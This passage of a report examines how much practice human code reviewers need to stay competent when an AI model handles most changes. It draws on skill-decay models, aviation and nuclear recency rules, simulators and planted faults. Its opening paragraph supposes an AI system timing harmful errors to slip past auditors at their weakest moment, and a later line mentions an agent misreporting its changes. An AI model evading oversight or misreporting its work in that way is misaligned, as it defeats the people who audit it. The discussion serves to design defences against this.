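Clustering could also be deliberate. Research on AI control studies how to keep AI systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm, partly by having trusted people audit suspicious outputs. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors on average. It misses 78.5% at the start of a failure that follows a long working spell, so an attacker who could choose the timing would choose that moment.

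A 50% floor would be better but still weak against repeated attempts. If detections are independent, an attacker who tries five times has about a 97% chance of getting at least one error past the auditors. Catching 99% of attempts would require a skill level of 15.5, more than six times what the organisation with the middle checker maintains. An attacker could also choose a class of error that the auditors have not practised on. Human skill would therefore have to be one of several protections against this threat.

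To set a minimum level of unaided skill, someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable during a failure, because Gan and Gan's calculation doesn't determine that level. A hospital will probably decide differently from a company whose worst error is charging the wrong late fee.

### Accepting more false alarms during a failure

The company can also catch more errors without improving anyone's skill by telling reviewers to reject changes on weaker evidence while the model is down. The table shows the simulated effect of raising the tolerated false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%.

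| | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at first failure, middle checker | 50.0% | 78.9% |
| Detection at first failure, best checker | 21.5% | 50.6% |
| Skill needed to catch 90% | 8.31 | 4.26 |

The organisation with the best checker would now meet a 50% floor with the little skill it has, and meeting a 90% floor would take about half as much skill as before. These figures treat the level of skill at the start of the failure as fixed. An organisation that planned in advance to tolerate more false alarms might invest less in skill, but Gan and Gan did not calculate how much less.

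The extra false alarms use up reviewers' time. During an outage, the desk's six reviewers have time for 192 reviews a day. Suppose nearly all changes are safe and each rejected one needs a second 15-minute review. The desk could then handle about 183 changes a day with 5% false alarms, and about 160 with 20%. Handling 23 fewer changes a day may be acceptable for a few days, but it would be hard to sustain for months.

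Delaying decisions is the extreme case of this approach, since an organisation that holds back every change lets no errors through. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it can safely wait, suspend the service or bring in independent experts in time. Most of the desk's changes could wait a few hours for the model to return, but urgent repairs could not. The company could therefore hold the other changes and set a strict floor for urgent repairs, which only the reviewers who handle those repairs would have to keep meeting.

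## Working out how much practice maintains that level

Once the software company has set a target for its reviewers' unaided skill, it has to decide how much practice will keep them at that level. Several mathematical models published in 2026 express this as the fraction of the work that people must do themselves. Depending on the assumptions, that fraction can be under 10% or around 90%, mainly because nobody has measured how much disuse lowers this kind of skill relative to how much practice raises it.

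### How skill settles when people do a fixed share of the work

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, consider a person who faces a steady stream of similar tasks, does some of them unaided and delegates the rest to an AI. Write $\theta$ for the person's skill, from 0 to 1, and $p$ for the fraction of tasks delegated. Skill changes over time at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta)-\Delta\,p\,\theta\big]$$

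The first term in the square brackets is learning, which is larger when the person does more of the tasks and has more left to learn. The second term is decay, which is larger when the person delegates more and has more skill to lose. The number $\Delta$ is the strength of decay relative to learning. The factor in front of the brackets slows change when skill is near 0 or 1, but it doesn't affect the level where skill settles.

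If $p$ stays fixed, skill stops changing when learning and decay balance:

$$\theta=\frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}$$

Someone who does half the tasks unaided ends up at 0.91 if $\Delta$ is 0.1, but at 0.33 if $\Delta$ is 2. Their initial skill affects only how long they take to get there. Solving the same equation for the human share, $u=1-p$, gives the share needed to hold a chosen level of skill:

$$u=\frac{\Delta\theta}{1-\theta+\Delta\theta}$$

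To apply this to the desk, the company has to convert error rates into skill. Huang and Vishnoi measure poor performance by a loss of $(1-\theta)^2$, where $\theta$ is skill. If the company treats its error rate as that loss, a reviewer who gets 4% of changes wrong has a skill of 0.8, because $(1-0.8)^2=0.04$. An out-of-practice reviewer who gets 10% wrong has a skill of 0.68, and the desk's model, which gets 1% wrong, has a skill of 0.9. The table shows the share of the work people would have to do to hold each level.

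| Skill to hold | $\Delta=0.02$ | $\Delta=0.1$ | $\Delta=1$ | $\Delta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 (10% errors) | 4% | 18% | 68% | 81% |
| 0.8 (4% errors) | 7% | 29% | 80% | 89% |
| 0.9 (1% errors) | 15% | 47% | 90% | 95% |

The last few points of accuracy take a lot more practice. With $\Delta$ at 0.1, cutting errors from 10% to 4% takes another 11% of the work, and cutting them from 4% to 1% takes another 19%.

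These figures assume that total disuse would eventually reduce skill to zero, which at the desk would mean getting every change wrong. People without training would get about 30% of routine changes wrong, so their skill is 0.45. Huang and Vishnoi's more general equation lets skill drift down to a default level instead of to zero. With a default of 0.45, keeping skill at 0.8 takes 3% of the work when $\Delta$ is 0.02, 15% when it is 0.1, and 78% when it is 2. The requirement falls by about half when decay is weak, but only slightly when it is strong.

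None of these values of $\Delta$ was measured. Huang and Vishnoi use 2 as the default in their graphs, and they offer the model as a guide to general patterns rather than a calibrated description of people. Other models set $\Delta$ implicitly. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) study how intensively firms should use AI. Under their law of learning and forgetting, which *The Capability Transfer* (2026) restates, skill settles at a person's full potential multiplied by the share of work they do unaided. Holding 80% of potential therefore takes 80% unaided work, the same as setting $\Delta$ to 1.

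*Managing the Human Fallback* assumes that people learn from the occasions when the AI fails, so they need to be involved in more of the work as failures become rarer. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, uses that paper's formula to calculate the share of work that must involve people. The result is 92% for radiology, with an AI that fails 10% of the time, and 75% for software development, with one that fails 30% of the time. With the other software figures unchanged, a failure rate of 1% would give 99%. These percentages are a poor guide to practice routing, because it gives people cases to judge even when the AI doesn't fail. *Managing the Human Fallback* also considers versions of its model in which people learn something without any failures, and in those the required share can level off well below 100%.

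### Estimating the strength of decay

An organisation could estimate $\Delta$ from its own records. Huang and Vishnoi suggest recording, for each time period, the share of tasks a person delegated and how well the person did on unaided tasks. The unaided tasks should be a random sample, because tasks that a person chooses or a deferral rule assigns may be unusually hard or easy.

They illustrate the method with invented data in which delegation rises from 20% to 38% over four periods and skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. Between the first two periods, practice alone should have raised skill by about 0.05. Skill fell by 0.02 instead, so disuse must have lowered it by about 0.07. Dividing that loss by the amount of disuse, and combining all the periods, gives a $\Delta$ of about 2.4.

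This procedure assumes a speed of learning and estimates only the decay. If the company used periods half as long, the same person would lose 0.01 instead of 0.02, and the first step would give a $\Delta$ of about 2.1 instead of 2.4, although nothing about the person had changed. The company would need to estimate the speed of learning too, for example from the progress of new reviewers.

### What changes when delegation follows performance

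So far $p$ has been fixed. In the full model, people delegate more when the AI does better than they do, and less when it does worse:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\kappa\,p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2-(1-\theta_a)^2\big]$$

Here $\theta_a$ is the AI's skill and $\kappa$ is how quickly people change their habits. Huang and Vishnoi write about individual learners, but the same feedback between skill and practice arises when the company keeps re-estimating its deferral rule.

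This feedback produces two stable outcomes. People either reach full skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose all their skill. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome, so two people who begin with almost the same skill and habits can end up far apart. The less skilled someone is, the less delegation it takes to push them over the boundary.

With a better AI, more starting points lead to the low-skill outcome. When $\Delta$ is 0.1, a reviewer with a skill of 0.8 who works with an equally skilled AI ends up in the low-skill outcome if they start with more than 71% of the work delegated. That threshold is at most 53% with an AI at 0.9 and at most 34% with one at 0.95.

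Huang and Vishnoi prove that someone who starts out less skilled than the AI may do better with it at first but will eventually do worse than they would have without it. In their simulations, a more capable AI can make the period of apparent gains much longer. A company that compared results after six months might therefore conclude that delegation was working.

Both this proof and the high-skill outcome assume that enough practice makes a person perfect, so a diligent person eventually overtakes any AI that makes mistakes. That assumption doesn't fit the desk, where the AI makes fewer errors on routine changes than even a practised reviewer. If no amount of practice closes that gap, a rule that assigns work by performance will move all the routine changes to the AI, however skilled the reviewers are at the start. The high-skill outcome then disappears, and only overriding the rule can keep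 people practising.

The two outcomes are a prediction, and the paper's only repeated-task data are invented. Huang and Vishnoi say it would count against the prediction if, for example, people's starting positions relative to the estimated boundary did not help predict their later unaided performance.

### What a minimum amount of human work does

Suppose the company requires people to do at least 29% of the work, regardless of how they compare with the AI. Delegation then can't exceed 71%. With $\Delta$ at 0.1, skill settles at 0.8 instead of falling to zero.

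If the AI's skill is below 0.8, people then start to outperform it, the rule sends them more work, and their skill climbs towards the high-skill outcome. If the AI's skill is above 0.8, the human share stays at the minimum, and the requirement stops the decline in human skill but doesn't reverse it. The company then has to keep the requirement in place for as long as it wants people to have the skill.

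Making delegation less attractive is a weaker safeguard than a fixed minimum, which still gives the reviewer work after their skill has slipped. Huang and Vishnoi consider adding a fixed penalty to every delegated task, which makes the AI look worse than it is. At the desk, the model's loss is 0.01 and a practised reviewer's is 0.04, so any penalty above 0.03 would keep sending work to the reviewer. But if the reviewer slipped to 10% errors after a long absence, a penalty of 0.04 would be too small to stop the rule from delegating that work to the model again.

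Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) find a similar condition in a model of whole populations, in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*. People either work unaided or rely on AI, and tend to copy whoever is doing better. AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce it, because the results become too alike. In one example, unaided work at full skill is worth 1, and AI-assisted work is worth 0.6, minus up to 0.25 as its use spreads. If people switch only by copying others and the skill of AI users can fall below 0.35, there are two stable outcomes, one of them low-skill. If something keeps their skill above 0.35, the low-skill outcome disappears, because unaided work is worth more even when everyone else uses AI.

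Originality has little value in code review, so the 0.25 deduction would not apply and the floor would have to be 0.6. In both models, a floor gets people out of the low-skill outcome only if it keeps their unaided work competitive with the AI. If the AI is better than any reviewer, the company can expect a floor to preserve a reserve of skill, but not to restore the old division of work.

### A simulation of reserving 10% to 40% of tasks

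The most specific figures for practice come from *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026). Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who start with a capability of about 0.8 out of 1 and delegate about 10% of their tasks to an AI with a capability of 0.9. These people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate more. The AI is unavailable in 5% of time steps. Park and colleagues reserved different shares of tasks for unaided work, ran each version 50 times for 200 steps and recorded capability at the end.

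| Tasks reserved for people | Final capability | Gain over no reserve | Loss from the starting 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | | 80% |
| 10% | 0.218 | 37% | 73% |
| 20% | 0.305 | 92% | 62% |
| 30% | 0.418 | 163% | 48% |
| 40% | 0.528 | 232% | 34% |

In Park and colleagues' figures, people who start at a capability of 0.8 and reserve 20% of tasks, or one day a week, for work without AI end at 0.305, a loss of well over half. Park and colleagues nevertheless describe this as a modest requirement that preserves most of people's capability, and they emphasise the 92% gain it produces. The gain looks large because the comparison group has almost no capability left. Only the 40% reserve passes 0.5, which they mark as the threshold for resilience.

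They also say that each extra 10% of practice brings a larger benefit than the one before. This is true up to 30%, but the step from 30% to 40% adds 0.110, slightly less than the 0.113 from 20% to 30%.

The results depend heavily on the rates of learning and forgetting. Park and colleagues' equation for capability is close to Huang and Vishnoi's. If people do a fixed share of the work, capability settles at a level given by almost the same formula, with $\Delta$ equal to the forgetting rate divided by the learning rate. Their baseline rates are 0.03 for forgetting and 0.05 for learning, so $\Delta$ is 0.6. The formula then gives 0.29, 0.42 and 0.53 for reserves of 20%, 30% and 40%. These are nearly the same as the simulation's results, which suggests that the results for these reserves mostly follow from the assumed ratio of the two rates. The formula matches the simulation less well at 10%,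 where it gives 0.16.

Park and colleagues fitted forgetting rates to real studies, but those fits don't support the ratio. For pilots and for doctors who perform colonoscopies, they set the learning rate to 1 and estimated only forgetting. Taken at face value, those rates imply that maintaining a capability of 0.8 requires doing less than 1% of the work for pilots and about 7% for doctors. A separate fit to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, which used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, implies about 55%, and the simulation's own rates imply about 71%. These estimates vary too widely to tell an organisation how much practice its staff need.

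Another problem with the fit for pilots is that it treats a failure rate as a loss of capability. It relies on a study in which, according to Park and colleagues, 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness. They treat this as a 38% loss, reasoning that nearly all the pilots would once have passed. But the share of pilots who fail doesn't show how far their scores have fallen. Suppose pilots' scores used to average 80 with a standard deviation of 4, and the pass mark is 72. About 2% would fail. If the average dropped to 73.2, 38% would fail, although the average score would have fallen by only 8.5%. The estimated forgetting rate would then be about a fifth of the one Park and colleagues use.

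They also fit a forgetting rate to the mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, although its results probably reflect more a failure to learn than forgetting.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that existing evidence doesn't establish their model's structure, including its prediction of a sudden collapse once AI passes a certain capability. They call that threshold a hypothesis, and the same caution should apply to the practice figures. The simulation gives a reason to doubt that one day of practice a week is always enough, but it can't show how much is.

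### Why the share of cases may be the wrong measure

All of these models treat skill as a function of the fraction of work a person does. In Huang and Vishnoi's derivation, the average change in skill depends on the fraction of tasks delegated in each period, not the number of tasks. Someone who does 10 tasks out of 100 ends up as skilled as someone who does 1,000 out of 10,000.

This is reasonable for a student with a fixed amount of homework, because each problem the AI solves leaves the student one fewer to practice on, but it makes less sense for a review desk. Suppose reviewers judge 80 of the desk's 1,000 daily changes and $\Delta$ is 0.02. The formula predicts that they will get about 3.5% wrong. If the company doubles its output to 2,000 changes a day and the model handles all the extra ones, the reviewers still judge the same 80 changes, but their share halves. The formula then predicts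 that their error rate will rise to about 10.5%, though there is no good reason to expect this when their own work hasn't changed.

People forget when they go without practice, however many cases a machine handles in the meantime. So it makes more sense to count how many cases each person judges and how long they go between them than to set a percentage of all cases. At high volume, a tiny percentage can still be a lot of practice. One percent of the desk's changes is only 10 a day, but 1% of the posts on a large online platform could keep thousands of moderators busy.

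The spacing of practice also matters. Suppose each reviewer practices for 12 full days a year, at 32 changes a day. The company could schedule one day a month or all 12 in a row each January, with the same number of cases and the same share of the work. Research on skill decay gives accuracy a half-life of 6.5 months. If that applies here and each round of practice restores full skill, a reviewer on the monthly schedule would never fall much below 90% of the trained gain, while one on the annual schedule would have less than 30% left by the following January.

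The assumption favours the monthly schedule, because one day may not be enough to restore everything lost in a month. But experiments on memory have long found that people usually retain more from practice spread over time than from the same amount packed together. This research supports spreading the cases out, but most of it concerns material simpler than code review, such as vocabulary, so it doesn't establish how far apart the cases should be.

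An average can also hide differences between people. Frigerio and colleagues found that skill can be distributed very differently in two populations with the same average skill and the same use of AI. People's skills stay similar when they switch often between unaided and AI-assisted work, but when they stick with one or the other, the population can split into highly skilled people and people who depend on AI. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) also finds that skills can polarise, because people who are better at judging AI output may put in more effort and improve further.

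The desk could split 80 changes a day evenly among its six reviewers, about 13 each, or give about 27 each to three of them and none to the others. The share is 8% in both cases, but in the second the company would have only three competent reviewers in an outage. Setting a requirement for each person, rather than a share for the whole desk, prevents this.

The kind of case matters as well. In *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a low-skilled worker who does a task suited to training by hand has a 30% chance of becoming high-skilled, compared with 5% for a repetitive task and none for a task left to AI. Delegating either kind of task to AI earns more in the short run, but the best long-run policy is for the low-skilled worker to do the training tasks by hand and delegate the repetitive ones. Yang and colleagues chose these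 probabilities for illustration, but the example shows how a large share of work set aside for practice could achieve little if most of it were repetitive.

The same share of work may not suit every skill either. In a version of Huang and Vishnoi's model with two skills, the skill that decays faster falls behind whenever people delegate. Enough practice to keep reviewers good at reading code might be too little to keep them good at tracing a billing error through several programs.

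### Counting the cases reviewers already receive

The desk's reviewers already judge 30 deferred changes a day without help. These count towards the human share, so the company only needs practice cases for the remainder. The next table shows what Huang and Vishnoi's formula would require to hold skill at 0.8, or a 4% error rate, if decay eventually reduced skill to zero.

| Strength of decay | Changes judged by people per day | Practice cases needed | Reviewers needed |
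|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta=0.02$ | 74 | 44 | 3 |
| $\Delta=0.1$ | 286 | 256 | 9 |
| $\Delta=2$ | 889 | 859 | 28 |

The proposed 50 practice cases a day would be enough in the first row but far too few in the others. The company's six reviewers can judge at most 192 changes a day, so they couldn't meet the requirement in the second row even if they did nothing else. Meeting the requirement in the third row would mean giving up most of the benefit of having the model.

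Counting cases per person gives a more useful calculation. Suppose skill fades with a half-life of 6.5 months and each case a reviewer judges closes a small fraction $g$ of the gap between current and full skill. If a reviewer judges $n$ cases a month, the fraction of the trained gain that the reviewer keeps settles at

$$q=\frac{ng}{ng+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the monthly rate of decay, about 0.107 for that half-life. The desk's total volume doesn't appear in the formula. The company doesn't know $g$, but it can estimate it from the progress of new reviewers, by counting how many changes they judge before they have closed half the gap. The table shows the largest count at which each amount of practice would still be enough.

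| Share of the gain to keep | Deferred cases only (5 a day each) | With practice cases (about 13 a day each) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (about 9% errors) | 170 changes | 450 changes |
| 95% (about 5% errors) | 36 changes | 95 changes |

If new reviewers typically need 60 changes to close half the gap, the deferred cases alone would keep 80% of the gain but not 95%. Adding the 50 practice cases would be enough to keep 95%. If new reviewers need 300 changes, the practice cases would keep 80%, but keeping 95% would take far more.

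This calculation is rough. Experienced reviewers may need fewer cases than it suggests, because relearning is usually quicker than learning. But it also counts every deferred change as full practice for routine ones, which may overstate its value because deferred changes tend to be unusual. If a deferred change gives only a fifth as much practice as a routine one, the five a day count as one. The deferred cases alone would then keep 80% of the gain only if new reviewers closed half the gap within about 34 changes. Adding eight routine changes a day as practice would raise each reviewer's relevant practice about ninefold, instead of less than threefold.

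For a first trial, 50 practice cases a day is therefore defensible because it gives each reviewer about eight more routine changes a day, or roughly 170 a month, at a volume the team can handle. The company should set the requirement as a number of cases per reviewer per month, spread through the month, rather than as a percentage such as 5% of the work. It can calculate the percentage afterwards for its budget. It should also recalculate the number of practice cases whenever the model changes. If a better model deferred only 10 changes a day instead of 30, the company would have to raise the practice cases from 50 to 70 to keep each reviewer at 13 changes a day.

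## Choosing between live cases, simulators and planted errors

The software company's plan for 50 practice cases a day relies on live changes, where the reviewer's verdict decides what happens to the code. Reviewers could also practice in a simulator, judge old changes whose faults are now known, or look for planted errors, which are faults deliberately added to the work stream to give reviewers practice or test them. Pilots and nuclear operators have worked with automation for decades, and their regulators combine live work with simulators in different ways.

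### Manual flying on ordinary flights

In *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines that an analysis of flight data had found a rise in manual handling errors. The agency encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in training and also on ordinary flights, for example when workload was low. It was concerned that pilots who used automation continuously might become slower to recover an aircraft in trouble.

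The FAA gave more detailed advice in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). It encouraged pilots to fly the whole departure and arrival by hand at least periodically, and perhaps an entire flight where practicable. It said the captain should decide case by case, based on the weather, traffic, time of day, condition of the aircraft and experience of the crew. It advised against blanket rules, such as a ban on manual flying at night. It also advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence".

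Neither notice is binding, but the FAA does enforce one quota. It is a recency rule, which requires people to have done a task a set number of times recently to stay qualified. Gan and Gan report that airline pilots may not serve unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days. The regulation allows pilots to do these in an approved simulator.

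A recency rule protects only the skills it requires people to practice. Casner and colleagues tested active Boeing 747 pilots, who had presumably met the recency rule for pilots. Nearly all of them made errors when they navigated without the flight computer, a skill the rule doesn't cover.

Airlines also regularly train and check pilots in simulators. A rule published in 2013 gave airlines until 2019 to add exercises that pilots must fly by hand, including departures and arrivals, recovery from a stall, and flight without a reliable airspeed reading.

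*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that three years after the first notice, the FAA still didn't know whether pilots were flying by hand more often. Senior FAA officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Of nine randomly selected airlines, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these restricted it to "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

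Simulator sessions did not guarantee manual practice either. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots must fly by hand. One pilot who conducted official evaluations told the auditors that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can during a test, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

Pilots' accounts may not be a good substitute for records. The audit describes a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. On a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, the pilots' average scores for manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2. Some pilots may have practised less than they said, or their practice may not have included flying on basic instruments, which the study tested.

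The auditors recommended that the FAA develop standards for deciding whether pilots get enough manual practice. The FAA agreed and pointed to its new training rule, but the auditors replied that the agency had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough. In its 2017 notice, the FAA asked airlines to assess manual flying in training but did not ask them to count how often pilots fly manually on ordinary flights.

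The review desk could make a similar mistake. Its routing software can easily count practice cases, but a reviewer short of time might paste a change into an AI assistant before answering. The records would then show a completed case, although the reviewer had practised very little.

Regulators also disagree about how much practice belongs on passenger flights. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. It notes that FAA guidance from 2022 suggests the possibility of extensive manual flying in normal operations, but EASA recommends carefully assessing the conditions first. It also wants airlines to use flight data to monitor how manual flying affects precision and adjust their policies accordingly. The company could likewise track the errors in its practice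 cases and stop sending people the kinds of change they handle badly.

### Minimum shifts and simulator drills in nuclear power

US nuclear power plants have a stricter recency rule. The federal regulation *Conditions of licenses* requires a licensed operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to stay active. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours on shift under a licensed colleague's direction before they can resume, including a complete tour of the plant and all shift handover procedures.

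Reactor operators can't count simulator time towards the quarterly minimum, because they have to hold a position on the actual shift crew. But if the reactor runs steadily all quarter, an operator can meet the requirement mostly by watching it, with little practice at taking control.

Reactor operators practise for emergencies separately. US federal regulations (eCFR) require them to pass an operating test every year and to complete successive requalification programmes, each lasting up to two years and including a written examination. The standard programme lists 27 operations and failures, which apply where they fit the plant's design. Operators practise 12 every year, including reactor startups, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years, including a broken steam line and a fault in an automatic control system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)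 can approve a programme based on a systematic analysis of the job instead of this list.

Operators can use a simulator for anything on the list that they don't perform at the plant. Some events, such as a loss of coolant, are too dangerous to stage in a working reactor for practice. The simulator has to respond as the real plant would, both in normal running and in accidents. If licence applicants use it to gain experience at the controls, its model of the reactor core must match the plant's most recent load of fuel. Plant owners have to test the simulator throughout its life and correct any differences they find.

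These figures were current in July 2026 but may change. In February, the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) announced a revision of the operator rules. In September, the commission proposed a broad overhaul of reactor regulation that would make the licensing of control-room staff more flexible, as gHale reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026).

The review desk could follow the nuclear rules by using live work to keep people familiar with the system and a simulator to prepare them for failures that rarely occur in live work. It could also adapt the 40 supervised hours to handle lapses, so that a reviewer back from six months' leave would spend a week judging changes alongside a colleague before anyone relied on their verdicts in an outage. But the desk can't use the required number of shifts to work out how many changes a reviewer needs, because running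 a reactor and reviewing code are such different jobs.

### Measuring how much live practice a simulator replaces

Researchers who study pilot training measure a simulator's value by how much flying time it saves. They train one group entirely in the aircraft and another partly in a simulator, until both reach the same standard. The transfer effectiveness ratio is

$$\text{TER}=\frac{T_c-T_s}{S}$$

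where $T_c$ is the flying time the aircraft-only group needs, $T_s$ is the flying time the simulator group needs and $S$ is the time the simulator group spends in the simulator. A ratio of 0.5 means that an hour in the simulator saves half an hour in the aircraft. That can still be worthwhile if the simulator costs less than half as much per hour.

The ratio usually falls as people spend longer in the simulator. Povenmire and Roscoe (1973) showed this with student pilots in *Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*. Students who trained only in a light aircraft needed about 45 hours of flying to pass their final test. Those who also had three hours in a ground trainer needed about 40, which gives a ratio of about 1.7. Students with 11 hours in the trainer needed about 38 hours of flying, so the extra eight hours saved only about two hours of flying and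 the ratio fell below 0.7.

This method measures how quickly people learn a skill, whereas the company wants to know how well simulated cases maintain one. It could adapt the calculation by counting cases instead of hours. Suppose reviewers who practise only on live changes need 170 routine ones a month to keep their error rate at 4%. Another group keeps the same error rate with 90 live changes and 100 archived ones. The ratio is then

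$$\frac{170-90}{100}=0.8$$

so each archived change replaces 0.8 of a live one. The company would have to run both schedules for several months to find out, because either group could coast for a few weeks on skill it already had.

The ratio doesn't help with emergencies that people can't practise live. A nuclear crew that rehearses a loss of coolant in a simulator saves no practice time on the real reactor, because it would never have practised that emergency there. The simulator's value in that case is the difference it makes to how the crew handles a real accident, which is much harder to measure.

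### Simulation with deliberate practice in medicine

Medical training provides some of the strongest evidence for simulators. In *Does Simulation-Based Medical Education With Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results Than Traditional Clinical Education?*, McGaghie and colleagues (2011) combined 14 studies of skills including inserting catheters, keyhole surgery and recognising heart sounds. Deliberate practice means repeating a well-defined task, with feedback, until the learner reaches a set standard. Simulation with deliberate practice produced much better results than traditional clinical training. The overall effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.76).

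It is hard to tell how much of this advantage came from the simulators. Trainees on a ward see whichever patients arrive and may get little feedback, while the simulation groups had repetition, correction and a standard to meet. Live practice organised the same way might have done nearly as well. This is a reason for the review desk to give reviewers feedback on every practice case, wherever the case comes from.

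The studies also concern people acquiring specific skills, mostly in procedures with clear steps. They don't establish that simulation maintains an experienced doctor's judgement. Gan and Gan cite the meta-analysis when they suggest that designed exercises may replace routine work, but they add that somebody has to check, for each task, whether the exercises cover the range of cases the work involves. A training course on ten common coding faults might teach those faults well but leave reviewers unprepared for others.

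### Planting threats in airport baggage scans

Airport security screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, but may go an entire career without seeing a real bomb. To give them threats to find, threat image projection software adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the scans of some real passengers' bags. If the screener flags the bag, a message explains that the threat was fictional; if not, a message reports the miss. The screener then checks the bag again without the added image.

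The method addresses people's well-established tendency to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners.

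In further laboratory experiments (*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, 2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that rare targets mainly made people's criterion for reporting a target stricter and left their sensitivity about the same. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a series of short retraining periods with frequent targets and full feedback worked. Afterward, people kept a better criterion even when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

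Planted errors may therefore help most when reviewers have stopped expecting to find anything wrong. They would do less for a reviewer who has forgotten how the billing code works, unless the feedback explains the fault well enough to reteach the code. It is also hard to show that projected threats make screeners better at finding real bombs, because there are too few real bombs to measure any improvement. The case for the method rests mostly on laboratory experiments and on how well screeners detect the fictional threats.

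People can also learn to recognise the planted items instead of getting better at searching. McCarley and colleagues (2004), in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, had volunteers look for knives in X-ray images of bags over five sessions. The volunteers improved entirely because they got better at recognising knives, not because they searched more effectively. Their performance dropped when the knives had unfamiliar shapes. A review desk that kept planting the same rounding error in the billing code could get a similar result.

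Planted errors can cause their own problems. In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like a bomb, and the software failed to reveal that it was a test image. Officials cleared the security area, disrupting flights for about two hours. People who often see fictional threats might also make the opposite mistake and assume that a real one is another test. Airports reduce this risk by having screeners respond to every apparent threat the same way, before the software shows them whether it was real.

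Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed changes to Linux, a widely used operating system, to see whether its volunteer maintainers would notice. The maintainers had not agreed to this, and in 2021 they banned contributions from the university and spent time rechecking earlier ones. The company's reviewers should know in advance that some faults will be planted, though not which ones.

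Planted errors can give practice to people who monitor automation as well as people who search for faults. The 2016 aviation audit found that only five of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring, and inspectors told the auditors they could judge monitoring only by listening to pilots' callouts. The auditors noted that trainers could instead check whether pilots detect a changed autopilot setting or a departure from the flight path. The equivalent for someone supervising a coding agent might be a summary that describes a change the agent never made.

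### Using old cases with known answers

An archive of past changes is the easiest way to give reviewers practice with reliable feedback. A fault in a live change may not surface for months, and by then reviewers may not remember why they approved it. But the company may already know that a change from last year overcharged some customers and had to be withdrawn. A reviewer can judge that old change, see the answer at once and study the fault while they still remember their reasoning.

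The known answers are less dependable for changes that appeared to work, because some of those changes probably contain faults that nobody has found yet. A reviewer who rejects one may be right even if the archive lists it as safe, so the company could have someone recheck the case before telling the reviewer the verdict was wrong. Archives also go out of date. Practice on last year's billing code may teach reviewers little about a payments library adopted last month, and a new coding agent may make different mistakes from the old one.

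People may also behave differently when nothing depends on the answer. In *The "Laboratory" Effect* (Gur and colleagues, 2008), nine radiologists performed better when interpreting breast X-rays in the clinic than when interpreting the same examinations later in an experiment. Archived cases may therefore understate how well reviewers do on real work, and reviewers may put less effort into them.

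### Comparing the four methods

The table compares the methods as a review desk might use them.

| | Live cases | Simulator | Archived cases | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Complete | Depends on how closely it copies the work | Real cases without real consequences, possibly out of date | Real setting with an artificial fault |
| Feedback | Often late or missing | Immediate | Immediate, if the recorded answer is right | Immediate for the planted fault, but not for anything else in the case |
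| Rare failures | Very few | Any that the designers think of | Only those that people have already found | As many as the company chooses to plant |
| Possible harm | A wrong verdict affects real users | Bad habits, if it differs from the real system | Bad habits, if the answers are wrong or out of date | An escaped fault, a false alarm or loss of trust |
| Main cost | Worse decisions on practice cases | Building it and keeping it current | Finding and checking suitable cases | Creating, tracking and removing the faults |

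Only live cases give reviewers practice at the whole job as it currently exists, so the other methods have to be judged against them. But live cases are poor practice at catching the model's mistakes, because the model makes so few. With 50 live practice cases a day, each reviewer would see one of its mistakes about every 12 working days, and even then might not find out that the model was wrong.

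Archived cases and planted errors can give reviewers many more mistakes to find than live cases do, but they make mistakes look more common than they are. A reviewer who finds faults in half of the practice set might start rejecting too many sound changes in the live queue. Experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggest that short periods with frequent targets can be useful, but their volunteers were searching images, so the result may not apply to reviewing changes. The company should track its reviewers' false-alarm rate as well as the number of faults they find.

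### When a simulator can replace live work

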